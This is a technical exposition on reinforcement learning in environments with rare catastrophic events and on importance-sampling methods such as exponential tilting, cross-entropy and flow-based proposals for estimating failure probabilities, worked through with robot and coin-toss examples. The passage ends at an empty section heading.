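# Reinforcement learning with rare catastrophic events, and importance sampling to estimate their probability

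## Why rare catastrophes defeat ordinary sampling

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act from rewards. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. Agents usually learn in a simulator, where they can gather a lot of experience and their mistakes do no real damage.

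Some environments contain rare but very harmful events, such as a market crash for a trading agent, a severed cable for a program that plans a telecommunications network, or a fall for a robot. These events can determine whether the agent's behaviour is good, but few of them occur in training or testing. Importance sampling is the usual remedy. A simulator generates the event far more often than it really occurs, and a weight on each simulated run corrects the average for the difference. Physicists used early forms of the method in the late 1940s, and engineers have since used it to estimate the rates of transmission errors and structural failures. *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events* (Frank, Mannor and Precup, 2008) applied it to agents in environments where the rare event occurs independently of the agent's latest action.

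### A robot and a gust of wind

In one of their examples, a sudden gust rolls over a robot on rugged terrain. The numbers here are invented for illustration. The robot carries loads across a field and earns 1 unit per crossing. A dangerous gust strikes one crossing in 100,000, and one such gust in ten catches the robot on a slope and overturns it, for a loss of C = 2 million units. The robot therefore overturns with probability p = 10⁻⁶ per crossing.

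A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, which here means choosing which path to take and how fast. The return is the sum of the rewards from some state onwards, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1. A state's value is the expected return from it under a given policy, and the value function V gives the value of every state. Policy evaluation means estimating V for a fixed policy. Control means finding a better policy, and most control methods use policy evaluation as an inner step.

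An agent can evaluate a policy by running it to the end many times and averaging the returns. Temporal-difference (TD) learning does not wait for the end. After a move from state s to state s′ with reward r, it makes the update

V(s) ← V(s) + α [r + γV(s′) − V(s)],

where the learning rate α is a small positive number. The bracket compares the old estimate for s with a fresher one, built from the reward just received and the estimated value of the next state. The update works because the true values satisfy the Bellman equation: V(s) equals the average of r + γV(s′) over everything that can happen next. For the robot, "everything" includes the gust.

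If we treat a whole crossing as one step and ignore discounting, the value at the start is 1 − pC = 1 − 2 = −1. The policy loses money, although on average 999,999 crossings in a million make a profit.

### How many trials a rare event needs

Let L be the loss from overturning in one crossing, which is C with probability p and 0 otherwise. L has mean pC and mean square pC², so its variance is p(1 − p)C², or about pC² when p is small. For the robot, the mean is 2, the variance is about 4 million, and the standard deviation is about 2,000. If overturning becomes rarer but the mean loss stays the same, the variance grows. For example, halving p and doubling C roughly doubles the variance.

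Crude Monte Carlo is the obvious way to estimate such a quantity. It samples from the nominal distribution, meaning the true distribution of the randomness in the environment, and counts how often the event occurs. Over m independent crossings the average loss has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)C²/m). Dividing by the mean pC gives the relative error, the standard deviation of an estimate as a fraction of the quantity it estimates:

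√((1 − p)/(pm)) ≈ 1/√(pm).

The cost C cancels, so a lower cost would not reduce the number of trials needed. The remaining term, pm, is the expected number of overturnings. Precision depends on how many overturnings the sample contains, and a long record of uneventful crossings adds very little to it.

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard deviations to each side of the estimate. For that distance to equal 10% of the true value, 1.96/√(pm) must equal 0.1, which gives m = 384/p. At p = 10⁻⁶ that is 384 million crossings, in which the robot would overturn about 384 times. Frank (2009) does this calculation in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, a master's thesis that extends the paper of the same name. Frank adds that probabilities of 10⁻⁶ or even 10⁻⁹ are not unusual in practice, and gives read errors on hard drives and overflows in network queues as examples.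 Biondini (2015), in *An Introduction to Rare Event Simulation and Importance Sampling*, sets a looser target of 10% relative error at one standard deviation and still needs 100 million samples.

| Probability of the event | Trials for a 95% chance of seeing it once | Trials for a 95% interval of ±10% | Time for the interval at one trial per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 384,000 | 4.4 days |
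| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 384 million | 12 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 384 billion | 12,000 years |

A faster computer improves these figures only by a constant factor, and that gain is cancelled when p is a few orders of magnitude smaller. Biondini gives the example of estimating the probability of at least 85 heads in 100 coin tosses. The exact probability is 2.4 × 10⁻¹³, but in a simulation of 100,000 such sequences, none had more than 75 heads, so the crude estimate was zero.

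### What zero failures show

Many safety tests end with no failures, but the result still puts an upper bound on the failure probability. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of N clean trials is (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives p ≈ 3/N, because ln 0.05 is very nearly −3. Any larger p would have produced at least one failure with a probability above 95%, so 3/N is a 95% upper confidence bound. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet had a disastrous complication. They credit it to Hanley and give it for samples of more than 30.

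Suppose the robot completes a million crossings without a fall, which happens about 37% of the time. The upper bound on p is then 3 × 10⁻⁶, so the bound on the mean loss is 6 units per crossing, while the robot earns 1 unit per crossing. To show that the policy makes money, we would need a bound on p below 5 × 10⁻⁷, which takes about 6 million crossings without a fall.

The 3/N figure is an upper bound, but people misuse it as an estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that cautious upper bounds can backfire when used in later predictions or decisions. For example, a policy with 1,000 clean trials gets a bound of 0.003 and a policy with a million gets 0.000003, so ranking the two by their bounds mostly ranks them by how much they were tested. The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and come from the nominal distribution,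 so a million crossings in calm weather give no bound on the risk in gusts.

### What happens to a learner

With α = 0.01, the TD estimate for the robot settles at +1 after a few hundred crossings, because every crossing so far has returned +1. It will probably stay there for hundreds of thousands more, although the true value is −1. An error bar computed from the sample does not reveal the mistake. Identical returns have a sample variance of zero, so the usual formula gives an error bar of zero width around +1.

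When the robot overturns, one update lowers the estimate by 0.01 × 2 million, from +1 to about −20,000. Each safe crossing afterwards removes 1% of the remaining error, so the estimate is positive again after roughly a thousand crossings, and the next fall is, on average, about another million crossings away. The estimate averages −1 over a very long time, but it is almost never near −1 at any given moment. A learning rate of one ten-millionth would limit each jump to 0.2, but the estimate would then take tens of millions of crossings to move away from its starting value.

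The problem is worse when the crossing has many states, because the simplest TD update changes only the value of the state from which the robot fell. The value of the state before it changes on a later visit, by a fraction α of the difference, and by then the estimate for the slope may already be drifting back up. Estimating the transition probabilities first and computing the values from them does not help either, because a gust that has not occurred gets probability zero. Frank cites an analysis by Mannor and colleagues, which found that errors in estimated rewards affect the values linearly, while errors in estimated transition probabilities have a strongly nonlinear effect.

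In control, sampling error can make an agent overvalue or undervalue a risky path. Before the first fall, the exposed path looks better than a sheltered one that earns half as much. Just after a fall, it looks hopeless, and an agent that stops using it collects no further evidence that could correct the estimate, even if the exposed path was the better choice.

Least-squares TD, which solves the Bellman equation using all the recorded transitions at once, can be an exception. In *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction*, Cheng and Weare (2024) proved that it can maintain its relative accuracy with far less data than crude Monte Carlo needs. In their test problem, a chain of n states, the error of crude Monte Carlo grew exponentially with n, while the relative variance of least-squares TD grew more slowly than n³.

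The reason is that the rare event in their setting is a sequence of common steps. Suppose the robot falls only after six successive slips, each with probability 1/10. The product is again 10⁻⁶, but one can estimate each factor separately. About 21,000 trials per slip, 125,000 in all, give the same ±10% as 384 million full crossings. This requires starting trials from every intermediate stage, which Cheng and Weare's theorem assumes. When they drew the starting states from the chain's long-run distribution, where the intermediate states are rare, the errors grew exponentially again, and with 80 states the estimator usually could not be computed.

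A single gust is one transition with a tiny probability, so it offers no such chain, and reprocessing the data cannot recover a transition they do not contain. Cheng and Weare also note that ordinary online TD, the step-by-step update above, converges very slowly when the event takes a long time to occur, even in problems where the least-squares version does well.

### Finding a failure, estimating its probability, learning from it

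The least demanding goal in studying the gust is to find a single example of the robot overturning. Engineers call this search falsification, and they can treat it as optimisation by scoring each simulated wind on how close it comes to tipping the robot and looking for winds that score higher. They need no importance weights, because one overturned robot proves that the failure can happen. It does not show how often, since the wind that the optimiser found might blow every winter or practically never. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) adds that falsification methods tend to converge on one failure, such as the most severe, and leave the other ways of failing unexplored.

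Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, distinguish two further goals, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure. The most likely failure is useful to a designer, but it does not give p, because p is the sum of the probabilities of all the wind histories that overturn the robot, and any single one contributes a negligible part. Acceptance and certification need the probability. Estimating it also does much of the work needed for the other goals. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) points out that the estimation finds failures along the way, and that one can pick the most likely from among them.

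The value function gives the expected return from every state, so to estimate it, the learner has to find out how much a gust reduces the return from each robot position. For control, it must then use these estimates to compare policies. Frank and colleagues therefore count an infrequent event as rare only if it also changes the value function substantially. The learner doesn't need to sample infrequent events that leave the value function unchanged.

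### Importance sampling and its ideal

Let x stand for everything random in one run, such as the timing and strength of the wind. Let f be its density under the nominal distribution and h(x) the outcome of interest: 1 if the robot overturns and 0 if not, or the return. The target is the mean μ of h under f. Now choose another density g, the proposal distribution, under which the event occurs more often. Multiplying and dividing by g changes nothing:

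μ = ∫ h(x) f(x) dx = ∫ h(x) w(x) g(x) dx, with w(x) = f(x)/g(x).

The ratio w is the importance weight. One draws m runs from g, multiplies each outcome by its weight, and averages the products. This estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average, for any permissible g.

For the robot, the simulator can produce a dangerous gust in half of all crossings instead of one in 100,000. A crossing with a gust then has weight 10⁻⁵/0.5 = 2 × 10⁻⁵, and a calm one has weight of almost exactly 2. The robot now overturns in one crossing out of 20, and weighting gives 1/20 × 2 × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁶, the true probability. An interval of ±10% takes about 7,300 crossings instead of 384 million. The simulator's user has to know how often gusts really occur, since the weights depend on that number, but can use the simulation to estimate how often a gust overturns the robot.

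The proposal g must be able to generate every outcome that contributes to the estimate. Llorente and Martino (2025), in *Optimality in importance sampling*, give a sufficient condition, that g is positive wherever f is. Biondini gives the exact condition, which is weaker and requires g to be positive only where the product h(x)f(x) is not zero. A simulator that puts a gust in every crossing meets this weaker condition for estimating the probability of overturning, because calm crossings contribute nothing to that probability, and it reduces the number of runs needed to about 3,500. The same simulator fails the condition for estimating the value of the policy, because nearly all of the income comes from calm crossings, which it never generates. The weighted average then converges to −2 instead of −1, and drawing more samples makes the estimate look more precise without correcting it.

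How well a permissible proposal performs depends on the variance of the weighted average,

(1/m) [∫ h(x)² w(x) f(x) dx − μ²].

Crude Monte Carlo has the same formula with w = 1. A good proposal therefore samples more often than the original distribution where h²f is large, which makes the weights small there, and less often where h²f is small, which makes the weights larger. In the robot's case, simulating gusts in half of the crossings reduces the variance of a single sampled return from 4 million to about 81.

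The best choice follows directly. If h is never negative, take

g₀(x) = h(x) f(x)/μ.

Every weighted sample h(x)w(x) then equals μ, so the variance is zero and one run gives the exact answer. For a failure probability, this zero-variance distribution is the nominal distribution restricted to the runs that fail, so it includes only gusts that overturn the robot, in their natural proportions. When outcomes have both signs, as the robot's return does, Llorente and Martino show that the optimal density is proportional to |h(x)|f(x) and that some variance remains. For the robot, this variance is about 8 per sample. Estimating the losses separately from the earnings makes zero variance possible again.

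We cannot use g₀ directly because its denominator is μ, the quantity we want to estimate, and sampling from it would require knowing in advance which winds overturn the robot. But we can compute the numerator for any particular wind by running the simulator, checking whether the robot falls, and multiplying the result by the known density f. Llorente and Martino observe that this is enough to build adaptive methods, which adjust a proposal step by step towards g₀. Frank, citing Asmussen and Glynn, notes that sampling in only rough proportion to |h|f can already reduce the variance greatly.

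A poorly matched proposal can be worse than ordinary sampling. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, warns that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy but can also give infinite variance. The variance typically becomes infinite when g has thinner tails than f. If the proposal makes moderate gusts common but the most violent ones rarer than they really are, the weights of the violent gusts grow without limit, and the estimate depends on runs that almost never occur, as it does in ordinary sampling.

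In Biondini's coin example, the zero-variance distribution makes all sequences with 85 or more heads equally likely and excludes the rest. A coin that lands heads 70% of the time approximates this distribution reasonably well, and better than a fair coin does. With the biased coin, about 40 sequences in 100,000 reach 85 heads, each with a weight below 10⁻⁹. Biondini notes that a stronger bias might do better, and no general rule gives the right amount of bias for every problem.

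## Choosing what to sample: Bucklew's large-deviations method

In Biondini's coin example, a 70% bias towards heads made an otherwise infeasible estimate feasible, but that bias was a guess. When a rare event depends on the sum or average of many random terms, one can calculate the bias instead. Bucklew (2004), in *Introduction to Rare Event Simulation*, based a general treatment of importance sampling on that calculation. It comes from large-deviations theory, the branch of probability that describes how fast the probabilities of extreme averages shrink and how the individual terms behave when such an average occurs. Bucklew aimed to treat many simulation problems from this point of view, using a single theorem about sequences of random vectors. When a rare event happens, it usually happens in something close to its most probable way, so the proposal distribution should make that way typical.

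Sequences of 100 fair tosses with at least 85 heads contain 85.2 heads on average, so most of them only just reach the threshold. A coin that lands heads 85% of the time produces very similar sequences. Biondini derived an exact formula for the variance at every possible bias and found the minimum at 85%. The last column of the table is calculated from that formula.

| Probability of heads in the proposal | Sequences that reach 85 heads | Sequences needed for 10% relative error |
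|---|---|---|
| 50% (nominal) | 2.4 × 10⁻¹³ | 4 × 10¹⁴ |
| 70% | 0.04% | 300,000 |
| 85% | 57% | 540 |
| 95% | over 99.9% | 700,000 |

The 95% coin reaches the threshold almost every time, yet it does worse than the 70% coin. Sequences with exactly 85 heads make up 83% of the probability we want to estimate, and the 95% coin produces one only about once in 10,000 tries. When it does, that sequence has about six trillion times the weight of a typical sequence with 95 heads. So the share of runs that hit the event is a poor guide to how good a proposal is.

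### The rate function and exponential tilting

Let X₁, …, Xₙ be independent draws from a density f, let Sₙ be their sum, and let a be a threshold above their mean. We want pₙ = P(Sₙ ≥ na), the probability that the average is at least a. The calculation uses two functions:

Λ(θ) = log E[exp(θX)] and I(a) = max over θ of [θa − Λ(θ)].

Λ is the cumulant generating function, whose slope at θ = 0 is the mean of X. I is the rate function, which is zero at the mean and grows as a moves away from it. Both come out of a short argument. For any θ > 0, the quantity exp(θ(Sₙ − na)) is at least 1 when the event occurs and positive when it does not, so its expected value is at least pₙ. Because the terms are independent, that expected value equals exp(−n[θa − Λ(θ)]). The best choice of θ gives

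pₙ ≤ exp(−nI(a)).

Cramér's theorem shows that the exponent is exact, in the sense that (1/n) log pₙ tends to −I(a). For the coin, I(0.85) is 0.270, and exp(−27.0) is 1.8 × 10⁻¹², about seven times the true probability. The theory omits a factor that changes more slowly with n than the exponential does, so a simulation is still needed to find the actual probability.

The same approximation shows how a single term behaves when the event occurs. Dorsman and Mandjes (2018), in *Stochastic Simulation*, start from the exact conditional density of one term,

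f(x) P(Sₙ₋₁ ≥ na − x) / P(Sₙ ≥ na).

If this term takes the value x, the other n − 1 terms have to supply the remaining na − x. Dorsman and Mandjes replace both probabilities by their large-deviation approximations and expand I around a. The slope of I at a is the θ that attains the maximum, and for large n the expression becomes

f_θ(x) = exp(θx − Λ(θ)) f(x).

This is exponential tilting, which multiplies the density by an exponential factor and renormalises it. The tilted density has mean Λ′(θ), and the maximising θ satisfies Λ′(θ) = a, so the right tilt moves the mean exactly to the threshold.

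Tilting keeps many common distributions in the same family. It shifts the mean of a normal distribution without changing its variance, and it turns an exponential distribution with rate λ into one with rate λ − θ. For a yes/no variable, it multiplies the odds by exp(θ). Raising the frequency of dangerous gusts in the simulator from one crossing in 100,000 to one in two was a tilt with exp(θ) of about 100,000.

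Under the tilted density, a run has importance weight exp(−θSₙ + nΛ(θ)). In every run where the event occurs, Sₙ is at least na, so the weight is at most exp(−nI(a)). This bound prevents any of these runs from dominating the average with a huge weight.

All of this requires X to have a light tail, meaning that E[exp(θX)] is finite for some positive θ. Lognormal losses have heavy tails and don't meet this condition. When tails are this heavy, a large total usually comes from one enormous term rather than a small shift in all of them, so even if a tilt could be defined, it would produce large totals in the wrong way.

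### Two standards of efficiency

A proposal that works at one level of rarity can fail at a rarer one, so theorists study how it performs as n grows and pₙ shrinks. Let Mₙ be the expected square of one weighted sample, where a run without the event counts as zero. The variance of the sample is Mₙ − pₙ², which cannot be negative, so Mₙ is at least pₙ². If pₙ shrinks like exp(−nI), then Mₙ can shrink no faster than exp(−2nI). A proposal is asymptotically efficient if it attains this rate. The correct tilt does so because no weight on the event exceeds exp(−nI). In crude Monte Carlo, every weight is 1, so Mₙ equals pₙ and shrinks only like exp(−nI).

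*On Asymptotically Efficient Simulation Of Large Deviation Probabilities* (Dieker and Mandjes, 2003) defines the same property by the number of samples needed for a fixed relative error, which may grow, but only more slowly than exponentially. Bounded relative error is a stronger property. It requires Mₙ/pₙ² to stay below a fixed constant, so that one sample size is enough however rare the event becomes.

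Glasserman and Juneja (2008), in *Uniformly Efficient Importance Sampling for the Tail Distribution of Sums of Random Variables*, worked out how far the tilt falls short of the stronger standard. The relative variance grows in proportion to √n with the correct tilt and exponentially with any other. If the tilt moves the mean to t but the threshold is a, the exponential growth rate per term is the height of the rate function at a above its tangent line at t. For the 70% coin, this gap is 0.061 per toss, which multiplies the number of samples needed by about 450 over 100 tosses. The two rows of the table differ by a factor of about 560.

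Recomputing the tilt during the run works better than keeping it fixed. If the first 50 tosses have produced 45 heads, only 40 of the remaining 50 need to be heads, so the bias can drop from 85% to 80%. Dey, Juneja and Agarwal (2012) note that such state-dependent tilting has bounded relative error, while the fixed tilt is only asymptotically efficient.

Both standards concern the second moment, but a small second moment does not guarantee a reliable error bar. Sadowsky (1996), in *On Monte Carlo Estimation of Large Deviations Probabilities*, points out that users estimate the variance from the same samples as the probability, and that the accuracy of this variance estimate depends on the fourth moment. If the fourth moment grows too fast relative to the second, a rule such as "stop when the estimated error is below 10%" becomes unstable. In practice, the proposal is seldom optimal. *Logarithmic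 Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (2025) analyses this case, including the required sample size, and proposes new diagnostics for it.

### A normal variable above 4

For a standard normal variable X, Λ(θ) = θ²/2, and the probability that X exceeds 4 is 3.17 × 10⁻⁵. The tilt says to draw from a normal distribution with mean 4 and variance 1. Half of the draws then exceed 4, and each of these gets the weight

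w(x) = exp(8 − 4x),

which is 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ at x = 4 and falls quickly beyond it. Completing the square in the integral for the second moment gives

M = exp(16) × P(X > 8) = 5.53 × 10⁻⁹,

while p² is 1.00 × 10⁻⁹. The relative variance of a single sample is M/p² − 1, or about 4.5. A 10% relative error therefore takes 4.5/0.1² = 450 samples, against about 3.2 million for crude Monte Carlo.

The exact mean matters little near the optimum. A mean of 4.12 gives the smallest variance, but it reduces the number of samples needed by only about four. Larger errors matter more, since the same precision takes 5,300 samples with a mean of 2 and 3,200 with a mean of 6.

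At a threshold of 6, the probability is 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰. Crude Monte Carlo would need 100 billion samples to estimate it, while sampling from a normal distribution with mean 6 takes about 690. For a high threshold b, the ratio M/p² is close to 1.25b, so the number of samples needed grows roughly in proportion to the threshold, while the probability falls steeply. The shifted normal is therefore asymptotically efficient but does not have bounded relative error, though the difference hardly matters at these thresholds.

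### When one tilt is enough

So far the event has been "the average is at least a", which lies entirely on one side. Now let A be any set of averages that count as failure, possibly in several dimensions, and let a* be the point of A where the rate function is smallest. Failures concentrate around a* as n grows, so the natural tilt moves the mean to a*. The bound on the weights used the fact that every failing average lies beyond the threshold. In several dimensions, the corresponding requirement is

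θ · (x − a*) ≥ 0 for every x in A,

where θ is now a vector. Geometrically, the plane through a* at right angles to θ has the whole failure set on its far side. We then call a* a dominating point. Sadowsky proved that a single tilt to a dominating point is asymptotically efficient. For well-behaved failure sets, the condition is also necessary if the fourth and all higher moments are to stay under control. Control of the second moment alone requires slightly less.

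The most likely failure point need not be a dominating point. In an example by Dorsman and Mandjes, the terms are exponential with mean 1, and failure means that their average is above 2 or below a lower limit c. If c is 0.3, a high average is more likely than a low one, since the rate function is 0.31 at 2 and 0.50 at 0.3. But the tilt to mean 2 is efficient only if c is below 0.119. For larger c, low failures are rare enough under the nominal distribution to look negligible, but the tilt makes them even rarer and gives them enormous weights. Dieker and Mandjes construct a case in which the best tilt has the same problems as crude Monte Carlo.

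The remedy is a mixture proposal of several tilts, each aimed at a different way of failing. Sadowsky and Bucklew showed in 1990 that such mixtures can be asymptotically efficient where one tilt is not. For each run, we pick component i with probability qᵢ and sample from its density gᵢ. The weight must use the density of the whole mixture, so it is f/(q₁g₁ + … + qₖgₖ). Since the denominator is at least qᵢgᵢ, the weight is at most 1/qᵢ times the weight for component i alone. For example, to estimate the probability that a standard normal variable is above 4 or below −4, we can draw half the samples around each value. A 10% relative error again takes about 450 samples.

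A finite mixture works when there are finitely many such points. Biondini mentions a case with infinitely many points, the length of a sum of random vectors, where failure is equally likely in every direction. A similar difficulty arises when an engineer wants the whole curve of failure probability against threshold, because the tilt for one threshold is exponentially inefficient for another. Glasserman and Juneja solve this with a continuous mixture of tilts, or with a finite mixture whose number of components grows with n.

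### Markov chains and queues

Successive steps in a reinforcement-learning environment are rarely independent. The standard model is a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the current one. Bucklew, Ney and Sadowsky extended the theory of the optimal tilt to Markov chains in 1990. For a chain, a good proposal has to change the transition probabilities between states as well as the distribution of the random amounts added in each state.

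Dorsman and Mandjes give the recipe for a sum that tends to fall but might at some point climb to a high level B. Let pⱼₖ be the probability of moving from state j to state k, and let Yⱼ be the random amount added in state j. Find a positive θ and positive numbers xⱼ such that

xⱼ = E[exp(θYⱼ)] × Σₖ pⱼₖxₖ for every state j.

This is an eigenvector problem, and xⱼ measures how favourable state j is for reaching B. The proposal tilts each Yⱼ by θ and replaces pⱼₖ by pⱼₖ (xₖ/xⱼ) E[exp(θYⱼ)], so the chain moves more often into favourable states.

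Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a motor on the robot warms by one degree in each gusty minute and cools by one degree in each calm minute. Calm turns to gusty with probability 0.1 per minute, and gusty turns to calm with probability 0.5. The motor fails if it ever gets 40 degrees above its starting temperature. Solving the equations gives exp(θ) = 1.8 and makes the gusty state nine times as favourable as the calm one. The proposal swaps the two probabilities, so calm turns to gusty with probability 0.5 and gusty turns to calm with probability 0.1. The motor now overheats in every run. Every run that starts in calm weather has the same weight, 0.2 × 1.8⁻⁴⁰, or 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹, which is the exact probability of failure from a calm start.

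The tilted chain is the zero-variance distribution in this toy problem, which is unusual. In general, the sum overshoots B by a random amount and the chain can end in different states, so the weights vary, but only within fixed limits. Dorsman and Mandjes show that the method has bounded relative error.

A fixed tilt can fail for networks of queues. Dieker and Mandjes review examples in which the relative error of a tilt becomes unbounded, and credit Glasserman and Kou (1995) with similar observations about queues. Empty queues cause the failure. One example has two servers in a row, the second slower than the first, and the goal is to estimate the probability that the total number of waiting customers reaches a high limit. The obvious tilt speeds up arrivals and slows the second server. This imitates a real overflow well while the second server is busy, but when its queue is empty, slowing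 it brings the overflow no closer. The altered rates still affect which event comes next, and some steps now multiply the weight by a factor above 1. A run in which the second queue keeps emptying can build up a very large weight before it overflows. One solution is again to let the tilt depend on the current state, with different rates when a queue is empty.

### The cross-entropy method

Tilting needs formulas for Λ and for the failure set, and a simulator of a robot or a power grid supplies neither. The cross-entropy method searches for a proposal by simulation. The user chooses a family of densities g(x; v) with adjustable parameters v, such as normal distributions with any mean, and looks for the member closest to the zero-variance distribution. Closeness here means the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Minimising it is equivalent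 to maximising

E[1{failure} log g(X; v)]

under the nominal distribution. The unknown failure probability has dropped out, because it only multiplies the expression by a constant. For a normal family with fixed variance, the solution is simply the mean of the failing samples.

Finding that mean requires failing samples, which are still rare. Biondini describes how the method avoids this problem by using a series of easier targets. The method needs a score for how close a run came to failure, such as the largest angle at which the robot leaned.

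1. Draw samples from the current proposal, starting with the nominal distribution, and score them.
2. Set a temporary threshold that the top 10%, say, of the samples exceed. If it lies beyond the real failure threshold, use the real one.
3. Give each sample above the threshold its importance weight, and fit v to these weighted samples.
4. Repeat with the new proposal until the temporary threshold has reached the real one.
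5. Draw fresh samples from the final proposal and compute the weighted estimate from them.

In the P(X > 4) example, the score is X itself, and we assume enough samples to ignore random error. In the first round, the top tenth of samples starts at 1.28 and has a mean of 1.75. The second round draws samples centered at 1.75, which raises the threshold to 3.04, and the weighted mean above it is 3.32. When the third round draws samples centered at 3.32, more than a tenth exceed 4, so it uses the real threshold and gives a mean of 4.23. A proposal centered there also needs about 450 samples for a 10% relative error. With 1,000 samples per round, the search adds 3,000 samples, but the total is still about a thousandth of what crude sampling needs.

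A first round of 1,000 draws has a 97% chance of containing no failure. With a yes/no outcome instead of a score, every sample would then look equally bad, and the search would have no direction to move in. Biondini notes that, for certain models, the method provably ends after a finite number of rounds. Even then, the chosen family may be unsuitable. For example, if failures lie symmetrically above 4 and below −4, their mean is zero, so a single normal with fixed variance ends up back at the nominal distribution.

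Splitting also approaches failure through intermediate levels of a score, but it never alters the distribution. It starts many runs in the ordinary simulator, copies those that reach the first level, continues each copy with new randomness, and repeats this at the next level. The estimate is the product of the fractions of runs that get from each level to the next. Subset simulation, which Au and Beck introduced in 2001, applies the same product to a fixed set of random inputs and uses a Markov chain to generate new samples within each level. If one sample in ten passes each level, estimating a probability of 10⁻⁶ takes six levels. Splitting avoids the errors that importance weights can introduce, and it works with a simulator whose densities can't be written down. But it relies even more heavily on the score. If runs on the most likely path to failure score poorly early on, the method discards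 them and copies others that don't lead to failure. Like least-squares TD, splitting does not help with a single sudden gust.

### Proposals learned from the simulator

In the cross-entropy method, the chosen family of distributions limits the proposal's shape. No mean and variance will make a normal distribution fit a failure region that is shaped like a ring or split into four pieces. Two methods from 2026 learn the shape as they run.

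*Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (Renganathan and Booth, 2026) deals with simulators so slow that a user can run them only a few hundred times. Renganathan and Booth fit a surrogate, a fast statistical model that predicts the simulator's score at untried inputs. They use a Gaussian process, which also gives the uncertainty of each prediction. They draw 10 million inputs from the nominal distribution, use the surrogate to compute how likely each one is to fail, and build a smooth proposal density around the likely failures. A share of the samples, which shrinks over time, still comes from the nominal distribution in case the surrogate misses a failure region. Every run of the real simulator improves the surrogate and also counts towards the estimate. The final estimate is the failure probability computed from the surrogate, plus a weighted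 correction from the real runs where the surrogate wrongly predicted whether the input would fail.

They tested the method on four problems with two to five inputs. In one, a mathematical function with four separate failure regions, the five starting points missed three of the regions, but the method had found all four after 45 runs. The failure probability was 9.1 × 10⁻⁵, and the estimate settled after about 200 runs. For a model of a loaded beam with a failure probability of 3.5 × 10⁻⁴, the method took about 75 runs. For a steel shaft under bending and twisting, with a failure probability of 4.7 × 10⁻⁶, it needed fewer than 100, while crude Monte Carlo would need about 21 million for a 10% relative error.

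These savings are possible because the score varies smoothly, so a few dozen runs are enough to estimate it well at many of the inputs in between. Renganathan and Booth acknowledge that sharp jumps in the score may slow the method down, that it scales poorly to many inputs, and that it does not handle discrete inputs directly. The proof that it will not miss a failure region holds only in the limit of infinitely many runs, so it guarantees nothing after 100. The 10 million nominal inputs also limit how rare a failure the method can handle. At a failure probability of 4.7 × 10⁻⁶, about 47 of them are failures, but at a probability a thousand times smaller, there would probably be none to build the proposal around.

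For problems with more inputs, Helal and Elvira (2026) use a normalizing flow, a neural network that transforms samples from a simple distribution into samples from a complicated one (*Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling*). Each step is reversible, so the density of every sample can be computed exactly, as importance weights require. Their method, FAMIS, passes several normal distributions through one shared flow to produce the components of a mixture. A penalty in the training objective pushes the components apart so that they don't all cover the same failure region. As in the cross-entropy method, training starts with an easier version of the failure event and gradually tightens it.

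The number of components can matter more than the amount of data. One test event has four separate regions in two dimensions and a probability of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. With two components, the relative error stayed between 38% and 51% as Helal and Elvira increased the training samples per round from 50 to 1,000. With four, it was between 1.4% and 3.3%. A user who does not know how many failure regions exist cannot rely on such a comparison.

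In a benchmark with 100 inputs and a failure probability of 3.4 × 10⁻⁷, the estimates from repeated runs had a relative spread of 6% for FAMIS, 12% for REIN, an earlier method with a single flow, and 23% for subset simulation. With 300 inputs, FAMIS and REIN both had a spread of 13%. Each FAMIS estimate used 72,000 simulator evaluations, including training. Crude Monte Carlo would need about 800 million to achieve a 6% spread in the 100-input case.

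A harder test used a funnel-shaped nominal distribution, in which one input controls the spread of the others. With 51 inputs, the true probability was 1.37 × 10⁻⁵, and FAMIS averaged 1.36 × 10⁻⁵. REIN averaged 3.0 × 10⁻⁶, less than a quarter of the true value, even though the spread between runs was only 3%. Helal and Elvira also report a logarithmic error for REIN that is larger than these two figures imply, so the exact size of the underestimate is uncertain. They attribute the underestimate to sampling that had settled in the wrong part of the failure region.

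## Learning the value of a fixed policy when disasters are rare

The methods so far alter the distribution of whole runs to estimate a single number. Policy evaluation needs the expected return from every state, and TD learning works with single transitions. Combining TD learning with importance sampling therefore requires altering the transition probabilities, and the best alteration depends on the values the agent is still learning. Frank and colleagues reduced this problem to adjusting one number per state, the probability that a rare event comes next.

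### The rare-event decision process

Reinforcement learning usually models the environment as a Markov decision process, in which the next state s′ depends only on the current state s and the action a. Frank and colleagues split the transition probabilities into two parts:

p = (1 − ε)f + εg.

Here p is the distribution of the next state. With probability 1 − ε(s), the environment follows its normal dynamics f. With the small probability ε(s), which can differ from state to state, a rare event occurs and g determines the next state. For the robot, f describes its usual movement along its path, and g describes the effect of a dangerous gust. Neither ε nor g depends on a, so the latest action can't cause the event or make it less severe. Earlier actions still matter, because they determine whether the robot is on a slope or on flat ground when the gust hits.

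A set of states is a rare-event set if the normal dynamics never lead into it, the environment can force the agent into it from at least one state, and removing the event would change the value of at least one state by a large amount. By this definition, a severed cable is a rare event in a telecommunications network with a single route between each pair of cities, but not in one with plenty of spare routes. The definition gives no threshold for "large". Since values depend on the policy, the same event can meet the third condition under one policy and fail it under another.

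### Kollman's algorithm

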